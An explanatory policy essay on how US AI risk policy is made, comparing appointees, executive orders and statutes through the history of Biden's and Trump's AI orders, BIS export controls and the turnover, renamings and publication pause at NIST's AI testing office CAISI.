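# Appointments versus legislation in US AI risk policy

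## What can appointees, executive orders and statutes each do?

A handful of federal bodies and the officials who run them make US government policy on the risks of advanced AI, such as its use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Congress has written little of it. As of June 2025, no federal law gave any agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

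The two bodies that carry out most US AI risk policy offer little evidence that more legislation would make it steadier. The government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a longer name in autumn 2026, has no statute of its own. It had three heads in 2026: the first lasted days, the second a few months, and the director of its parent agency has filled in since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The lack of a statute may explain that turnover, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, has a full statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and has also changed course sharply. In November 2026 it tightened its controls on advanced chips and brought back licence requirements from an earlier period.

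### Three bodies

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency of roughly 3,000 people that Congress founded in 1901. Szakal and Sunder (2025), in *NIST's Alignment with Administration Priorities*, trace the agency's work to the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress fix the standard of weights and measures. NIST takes measurements and writes standards but does not regulate, so a company that ignores its advice on AI breaks no law. The same limit applies to CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include testing AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

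BIS is also in the Commerce Department, but it can prohibit exports. It issues or refuses licences for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and its agents investigate violations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 585 funded positions there in 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Over the same period the bureau's funding roughly doubled, to about $190 million on the figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The office that reviews licence applications and writes the rules grew by only one position, from 217 to 218.

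The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), created by a 1976 statute, advises the president on science and coordinates the agencies that work on it. Its staff has ranged from a few dozen to well over a hundred, many on loan from elsewhere in government. OSTP cannot regulate companies or issue licences, and its influence depends on how much the president listens to its director.

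### The instruments, and how to undo each

Officials and legislators have seven main instruments between them. The table runs roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | How long undoing takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | An agency such as BIS | The same agency | Days to weeks |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company | Either side | Days or weeks, usually on notice |
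| Guidance memo | An agency or the White House budget office | The same office or its superiors | Days to months |
| Executive order | The president | The same or any later president; sometimes Congress or a court | A day |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from a statute | The agency, Congress or a court | Usually a year or more |
| Appropriation | Congress, with the president's signature | Congress; otherwise it runs out | Usually lapses within a year |
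| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature | Congress or a court | Years, if it happens at all |

BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters can have a large effect, but they are easy to withdraw. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to the AI developer Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The department lifted the restriction before the end of the month, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*.

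Voluntary agreements and guidance depend on consent. An agreement gives CAISI access to models that it has no power to demand, and the access lasts only as long as both sides want it. Guidance is advice that no one has to follow. NIST, for instance, is taking public comment until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring how much an AI system helps its users. Agencies do have to follow memos from the White House budget office, but a new budget director can replace those memos.

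Executive orders can do more than appointees, and a president can issue one the same day, without waiting for Congress or for an agency to write a rule. But Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that an order has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president the relevant power. An order also cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, and it may fail to achieve its aim. In his first week in office, President Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, but it was still open fifteen years later, when the Congressional Research Service published *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

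The same briefing gives an example of presidents reversing each other's orders. In April 1992 the first President Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. President Clinton reversed this in February 1993, the second President Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within about a month of taking office. Much of current AI policy could be reversed the same way. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments, and it ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The next president could revoke both parts with a single new order.

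Agency rules are normally much slower. The agency publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers them and issues a final text, and it must repeat these steps to repeal the rule. Companies can sue once the rule is final, and Congress has a short window to strike it down by simple majority if the president agrees. BIS is an important exception here, because ECRA exempts it from most of this procedure. The bureau filed its November 2026 chip rule on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the government's first policy response to a scandal involving the former chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. BIS could withdraw the rule just as fast, so for export controls, rules differ less from executive orders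 than the table suggests.

Congress funds offices through two kinds of law. An authorisation permits spending up to a set sum, and an appropriation provides the money. Congress can pass either without the other. CAISI has received appropriations without an authorisation. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would write the office into statute and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Either figure would be a ceiling, so appropriators could still provide $10 million or nothing.

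Officials have only a little room to make up the difference. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), but no appointee can appropriate them. The executive branch did find a loan of $10 million, spread over two years, from a government technology fund, which brings the office's 2026 funds to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

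A statute needs the approval of both houses and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Its advantage is that repealing it requires the same. The drawback is that most bills never become law. A bipartisan House task force recommended codifying CAISI in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, but the committee did not vote until June 2026. Any bill that has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

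### The officials, and who can remove them

The president nominates the heads of NIST, BIS and OSTP, and the Senate must confirm them. Once they are in office, the president alone can dismiss them, at any time and without giving a reason. Filling such a post can be slow. In February 2025, Axios (2025) reported that NIST had a temporary head and no nominee. The eventual nominee, Arvind Raman, had a confirmation hearing on 5 March 2026 (Nextgov/FCW, *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing*, 2026), more than a year after the post fell vacant.

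The CAISI director needs no Senate vote, so the Commerce Department can appoint or remove one quickly. Under President Biden, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the office's senior staff, including AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. When Chris Fall became director in spring 2026, a NIST spokesperson confirmed it by email to the trade publication MeriTalk.

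Acting officials fill vacant posts temporarily. In posts that need Senate confirmation, the law generally limits them to 210 days, with more time while a nomination is pending, to stop presidents from bypassing the Senate. The limit does not apply to the CAISI directorship, which does not need Senate confirmation. Raman became acting director in July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the department has no legal deadline for appointing a permanent director.

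Career staff work below the appointees. Agencies hire them on merit, and they normally stay when the administration changes. A manager who wants to dismiss one generally has to give notice and reasons, and the employee can appeal. Mass layoffs have separate rules, which courts enforce. The Commerce Department's website has carried notice of a court order delaying layoffs at the Census Bureau and two other Commerce offices. These protections don't stop employees from leaving and taking their knowledge with them. When GAO's auditors asked whether BIS had used its 2016 workforce plan after 2017, officials could not say because the employees who had worked on it were gone.

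Congress could also once forbid the president to dismiss an official except for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court took away most of that power in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it voted 6–3 to let the president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, and overturned a 1935 precedent, as the National Constitution Center explains. A separate ruling left the protection in place at the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that similar protections at other commissions with powers to sue, regulate or judge cases have probably fallen too. The heads of NIST, BIS and OSTP never had such protection, and the ruling closes off the most obvious way for a new statute to provide it.

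### How much a statute leaves open

Most statutes give an official power to decide policy within limits, which can be wide. Lawyers call this delegated authority. For example, ECRA requires BIS to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", but the bureau decides which technologies those are and how tightly to control them. Whether officials or statutes set policy therefore depends partly on how much a given statute leaves to the official.

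A statute's wording can leave a decision to an appointee. Under a June 2026 draft of the CAISI bill (House Science Committee, 2026), the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether the office should move within the department or become a separate agency. If the Secretary does the study, the draft uses "shall" to impose duties to Congress. A Secretary with no interest in the question can skip the study and so avoid those duties.

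Even an agency with a full statute can rely on weaker legal instruments for its daily work. When BIS considers a licence, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make their own recommendation, and there is a procedure for settling disagreements. According to GAO, this process comes from a 1995 executive order and a BIS regulation. Any later president could have revoked the order, but it has lasted through five changes of president, while the order on union notices did not survive one change of party. Since both were executive orders, their legal form cannot explain the difference. The export licence order probably lasted because nobody campaigned on the issue. A long-standing procedure does not guarantee the outcome, either. Officials at the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions they had all agreed on, without consulting them. BIS answered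 that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

### Two simple views

Delegation supports the Reagan-era Washington saying that "personnel is policy". If nearly every statute leaves the hard choices to an official, then that official makes the policy, and a good law achieves little when the official is indifferent to it. BIS is probably the best example. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, released them within weeks and tightened the chip rules in November, and Congress did not have to amend ECRA for any of it. Appointees can act within a day, but they can lose the job just as quickly, and their successors inherit the same powers with no duty to use them the same way.

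The rival view is that only law lasts. Obernolte has presented codification as a way to make CAISI's work permanent, MeriTalk reported. A Commerce Secretary can close an office that a Commerce Secretary created, but closing one that Congress created takes an act of Congress. A statute also gives staff a remit to cite when a new appointee wants them to do something else.

However, some arrangements have lasted without a law of their own. CAISI survived the change from Biden to Trump, though with a new name and a new mission. After the old export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents of both parties kept the licensing system running under emergency powers for seventeen years, renewing the emergency every year until ECRA passed. Supporters of legislation can fairly reply that these arrangements survived because each new president wanted them, and that a statute is meant to protect them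 under a president who does not.

The two camps also often measure different things. Someone who asks whether an office still exists will be more impressed by CAISI's record than someone who asks whether it has kept its purpose, experts, budget, published work and independence from the White House. A statute can establish an office and define its purpose, but it has much less control over who works there and how much money the office gets in next year's appropriation.

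## What survived when executive orders on AI were reversed?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It was the main source of federal policy on AI risk until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order gave agencies tasks on subjects from biological weapons to immigration. Congress had written few of those tasks into law, so the revocation is a good test of what survives when an executive order is reversed.

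### What revoking an order does

Trump revoked Biden's AI order with one line in Order 14148, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Agencies no longer had to carry out the AI order's instructions, but *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) explains that the revocation did not cancel what they had already done. An agency that writes a rule or signs a contract uses its own legal powers, and the president's order only tells it to use them. By October 2024, the Biden White House had reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks under the AI order.

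Revoking Biden's executive orders did not undo the actions agencies had taken under them, so Trump's advisers had to review those actions separately. Order 14148 gave that job to the heads of two White House policy councils. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave the AI part of the review to his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser. They were to identify any actions that stood in the way of "global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

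A finished rule can survive the revocation of the executive order that prompted it, because the law treats it very differently from a draft. Biden's order on AI had asked the Department of Homeland Security to finish modernising the rules for H-1B visas, which many foreign AI researchers hold. The final rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order, and it stayed in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would require AI developers to report to the government, but had not finalised it, so officials could end the project by doing nothing.

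Agreements and staff also outlast an order, though with weaker protection. NIST had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The agreements did not depend on Biden's order, but either side could leave them. Agencies had also hired more than 250 AI specialists. Civil service law governed their jobs, but new federal employees usually have few rights of appeal during a probationary period of a year or two. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees.

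Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Emergency law requires presidents to keep Congress informed, so in March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House to report that he had revoked Biden's order and to confirm that the 2015 emergency was still in effect.

### Six parts of the 2023 order

Six parts of Order 14110 bear most directly on AI risk or on the government's ability to manage it.

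| Part of the order | Legal root | What happened after revocation | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry | BIS never finished its rule | The June 2026 order relies on voluntary access instead |
| Testing institute at NIST | A Commerce Department decision under NIST's general powers | The department kept it and renamed it | Open as CAISI, with no statute of its own |
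| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Two statutes, of 2020 and 2022, as well as the order | The budget office replaced the memo in April 2025 | In force, with compliance plans due until 2036 |
| Shared computing for researchers (NAIRR pilot) | No statute for the pilot itself | The pilot continued | Still without a statute in June 2026, when a House committee voted to codify it |
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Conditions on federal research money | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 | The White House science office missed its August 2025 deadline |
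| Hiring drive for AI specialists | Existing civil service law | The drive ended with the order | A separate programme, the US Tech Force, now recruits technologists |

The reporting requirement put the most direct pressure on companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. Under the BIS proposal, a company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have had to report every quarter and share its safety test results. The act is one of the strongest statutes in the table, but it does not oblige a president to require these reports. A later president could order them again, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

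The testing institute fared better despite having much less legal backing. Biden's order asked NIST to develop guidelines and tests for AI but did not create the institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced two days later. Revoking the order therefore did not formally affect the institute, and Trump's officials chose not to close it.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics access to computing power, data and models that universities can rarely afford. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with companies donating some of the resources. A 2020 law had set up a task force to plan it, but no law required anyone to build it. It was still running in June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write it into law. Roll Call reported that Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, worries that otherwise advanced research might happen only "behind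 closed doors by large companies".

Screening of DNA orders went worse, although both presidents wanted it. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order the pieces of a dangerous virus. Under Biden, OSTP wrote a framework telling recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that check their orders and customers. In May 2025 Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it, asking for screening that the government could verify. OSTP missed the deadline, leaving research funders with a framework that was due for replacement and no new one.

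### The budget office's memos

The rules for agencies' own use of AI are the best case for the view that statutes preserve policy. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sets these rules and issued its first full memo on the subject in March 2024. A footnote in that memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists three sources for it: Biden's order, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022. The two statutes remained in force after Biden's order was revoked.

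Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. OMB director Russell Vought signed the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The new memo also rescinded the old one, so agencies were never without rules. According to a footnote in the new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the 2020 act "required the issuance of this memorandum". The act is also why agencies must publish plans for complying with the memo every two years until 2036.

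The new rules closely resemble the old ones, and Brookings found the continuity between the memos "more striking than the change". Every agency must still have a chief AI officer and publish an annual inventory of its AI uses. Before using AI as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. If the system falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Vought merged Biden's two categories of sensitive use, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one called "high-impact". He dropped two examples from Biden's list, election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. He also moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026 and added a requirement to publish any waivers.

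The statute probably accounts for less of this continuity than the footnotes suggest. The 2020 act required OMB to issue a memo within 270 days, by September 2021. It took an executive order to get OMB to comply, Biden's Order 14110, which set a 150-day deadline. OMB issued the final memo on the last day, 28 March 2024, two and a half years after the statutory deadline.

Legislation alone does not seem to explain which requirements survived. The annual inventory is in the 2022 act, but the chief AI officers, who also survived, began as a Biden policy that no statute required. The 2022 act also gives the budget director leeway, since the director must "consider" certain matters when writing the guidance, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Trump's officials could have written a much weaker memo and still obeyed both laws.

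The second Trump administration also had its own reasons to keep the rules. In December 2020, when Vought was also running OMB, Trump signed Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government, which introduced the inventories. Biden never revoked it, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites it beside the 2022 act as a reason why agencies must report. So Vought was partly restoring a first-term Trump policy that Biden's staff had made stricter. The statute may have ruled out having no memo at all, but there is little sign that anyone wanted that.

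### An order that Congress wrote into law

Trump's earlier AI programme is a clearer example of codification. In February 2019 he signed Order 13859, which told agencies to put more effort into AI research, share data and computing power, train workers and set technical standards. Congress put much of this into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a coordinating office within OSTP and an outside advisory committee, and gave NIST a lasting duty to work on AI standards. The act was part of a large defence bill that Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

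Under the act, Biden's officials then appointed an advisory committee and convened the task force that planned NAIRR. The act's definition of artificial intelligence has also outlasted several rounds of executive orders. Biden's Order 14110 used it, and so did Trump's Order 14179, which was meant to undo the effects of Biden's order.

Still, it's hard to say that codification saved the programme, because Biden did not revoke the 2019 order either. Even the guidance on regulating private uses of AI that OMB issued under that order in November 2020 remained in effect, and the 2025 memo refers agencies to it. No president has yet wanted to end what the act created, and Congress set the initiative to expire after ten years.

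Trump was also selective about which of Biden's AI orders to revoke. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Order 14141, on building data centres and other AI infrastructure. It had no statute of its own, and Trump could easily have added it to the list of 78. But according to Counsel Stack's legal notes, it stayed in force until 23 July 2025, when Trump replaced it with an order on the same subject.

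A basis in statute therefore did not reliably predict which parts of Biden's policy survived. Developer reporting had one and disappeared, while NAIRR and the testing institute lasted without one. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that when Congress requires an agency to produce something, a new administration will usually rewrite it instead of dropping it. However, only one of the six parts clearly fits that description, and OMB had ignored the same requirement for years.

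The incoming administration's preferences explain more of the cases. This explanation would be circular if the only evidence that officials wanted a policy were that they kept it, but for some parts there is independent evidence. Trump's 2020 order predates Biden's rules on government AI, and he announced in advance, in Order 14179, that burdens on developers would be removed. DNA screening does not fit even this explanation, because Trump asked for a stronger version and OSTP failed to deliver it on time.

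### Trump's change of course in 2026

Policy can also reverse without a change of president. Trump revoked Order 14110 and for most of 2025 presented the revocation as an achievement. In December 2025, in an order against state AI laws, he called Order 14110 "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Six months later he signed Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service observed that several of its tasks resemble ones in Order 14110.

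The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

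Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). BGR describes the June text as a scaled-back version of that draft. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it almost identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts could be right if the main change was to the length of the review. Industry representatives had objected that a longer review period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

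Opinions also differ on how big a reversal the order was. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats it as a sharp break. The White House presented it as the next step after the administration's earlier deregulation. One section of its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The Congressional Research Service judged that the order broadly continues the existing voluntary approach, with less attention to AI safety and more to security.

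Trump changed his mind about whether the government should organise testing of powerful models before release, but not about compulsion, since his order still rules out mandatory licensing. The tests under his order cover only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order also addressed biological and other dangers.

Leadership of the work also moved away from NIST, which publishes much of its work and on which Biden had relied heavily. Under Order 14409, the agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, and their tests are classified. In a June letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results, and asked the officials to let it continue publishing them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*,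 2026). Budd also wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

The new arrangements have the same weaknesses as the old ones. The Congressional Research Service found that Trump provided no new money and that the Treasury's 2027 budget request had not specifically asked for any for the clearinghouse. The order also left officials to define a covered model and, like CAISI's agreements, depends on developers' consent.

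Trump has continued to make AI policy by order since then. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order set no date for agencies to switch, and older documents keep their titles, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

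Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence" did not change the legal definitions of AI. An order cannot rewrite definitions that Congress has enacted, and lawyers such as Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, noted that the existing ones still apply. The order itself defines super intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, but only Congress can adopt it. Some agencies were still using the old term in early December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

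## How durable has the AI testing office at NIST been?

The Commerce Department created the AI testing institute at NIST in November 2023 at Biden's direction, and the institute has outlasted his AI order. Congress had no part in creating it, so the department could have closed it just as easily. Three years later the office is still open, but it is on its third name, it has no permanent director, and its most recent reports on individual AI models all cover Chinese ones.

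### From safety to standards

Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, became the office's first director in February 2024. The office had a budget of $10 million in March and a consortium of more than 280 organisations by December, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page from EA Crux Project.

The office signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It used the access they gave to test models with its British counterpart, publishing results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. That year it also released draft guidance to help developers measure and reduce their models' risks, and it helped start an international network of similar institutes, according to NIST's announcements.

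Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration. The administration did not include the institute in that month's AI summit in Paris. The institute also "narrowly" avoided major staff cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Trump set up on taking office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. CIO Dive reported that NIST as a whole lost key people and that the White House proposed cutting its budget, which raised doubts about how much work the agency could still do.

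In May 2025 officials were planning to rename the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June, the name had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the word "safety". Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

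The institute had never regulated anyone, so there were no regulatory limits to lift. It already had most of the tasks Lutnick listed: writing voluntary guidelines, making agreements with developers and running tests. When CIO Dive asked how the new body differed from the old one, the department's press office did not immediately answer. The changes were in emphasis. The office was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its current mission statement on NIST's website still includes all of these.

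The office kept testing models under its new name. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes its November test of another Chinese model. In early 2026 it agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI tools that agencies might buy. It also signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and in April it tested a newer DeepSeek model. This was a respectable amount of work for an office that had lost its director and nearly lost much of its staff a year earlier.

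### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns was out within days, and there are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to Hansen's summary in the trade publication MeriTalk. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

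*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different account from the Commerce Department, which said Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked someone else. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started, but they agree that officials selected him and then changed their minds. The Post's version explains more, because the department gave no reason for the reversal and the dispute with Anthropic would be an obvious one. It is a little odd that the White House discovered the connection so late, since Burns's LinkedIn profile listed the job, but a careless background check would explain that. Later reports have mostly followed the Post. Transformer wrote that the White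 House stepped in four days into Burns's tenure, and that people attributed the move partly to its dislike of Anthropic.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In May, under Fall, the office signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration kept up its testing partnership with Anthropic while fighting the company over military use.

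Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so the search can't have been under way for long.

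The department said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, sixteen weeks later, that there was still none. There has been no sign of an appointment since. Tests can continue without a permanent director, but Raman also has to manage the rest of NIST, and an acting head is in a weak position to argue with the White House or ask Congress for money.

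### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's June order on testing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One of the officials behind the pause was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

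The Journal relied on unnamed sources for its account of the instruction. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm it, saying only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Unnamed sources also told the Journal that some officials believed the June order was giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The case for secrecy is that a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help an attacker choose tools. The June order had just made the government's main cyber tests classified. In his letter of 30 June, which his office published in full, Senator Ted Budd argued that public findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

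The halt was partial. On 17 July the office released a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nine days after finishing it. Later that month it released a joint study with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Both are "open-weight" models, meaning anyone can download and run them. It is not clear whether Budd's letter had any effect. The Kimi K3 study is the latest model evaluation in NIST's list of AI news, which runs to late November.

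CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes results for American models, for comparison. On a test of how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. To find the limits of the American models, the office ran them with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were evidently still working in July.

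This makes it doubtful that fear of helping attackers was the only reason for the halt. A report on the hacking abilities of a model that anyone can download is at least as useful to an attacker as a report on one whose developer can cut off access. But a critical report on a Chinese model suits the administration's trade and security policy, while one on an American model might embarrass a company or prompt calls for regulation. Officials may have had better reasons that they did not disclose, but the public no longer gets the kind of separate report on new American models that the office published in 2024.

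Even the work on Chinese models has narrowed. In his action plan of July 2025, Trump told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI did so in its DeepSeek evaluation that September. The GLM-5.2 report has chapters on general ability, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship or propaganda. On 13 August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why such findings had stopped appearing, why Burns and Fall had left, and why publication had halted. He called the lack of a permanent director dangerous and set a deadline of 1 September for a reply (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

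CAISI continued to publish general guidance. In October NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the advice is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. In November the office released its draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). Budd had asked for CAISI and the NSA to work together, and they did so on the October document.

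### Closer to the White House

The office got its third name in the autumn, after Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September. NIST last updated its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, on 30 September. By 12 October news agencies were calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one followed a government-wide change of vocabulary and seems to have had little to do with the office itself.

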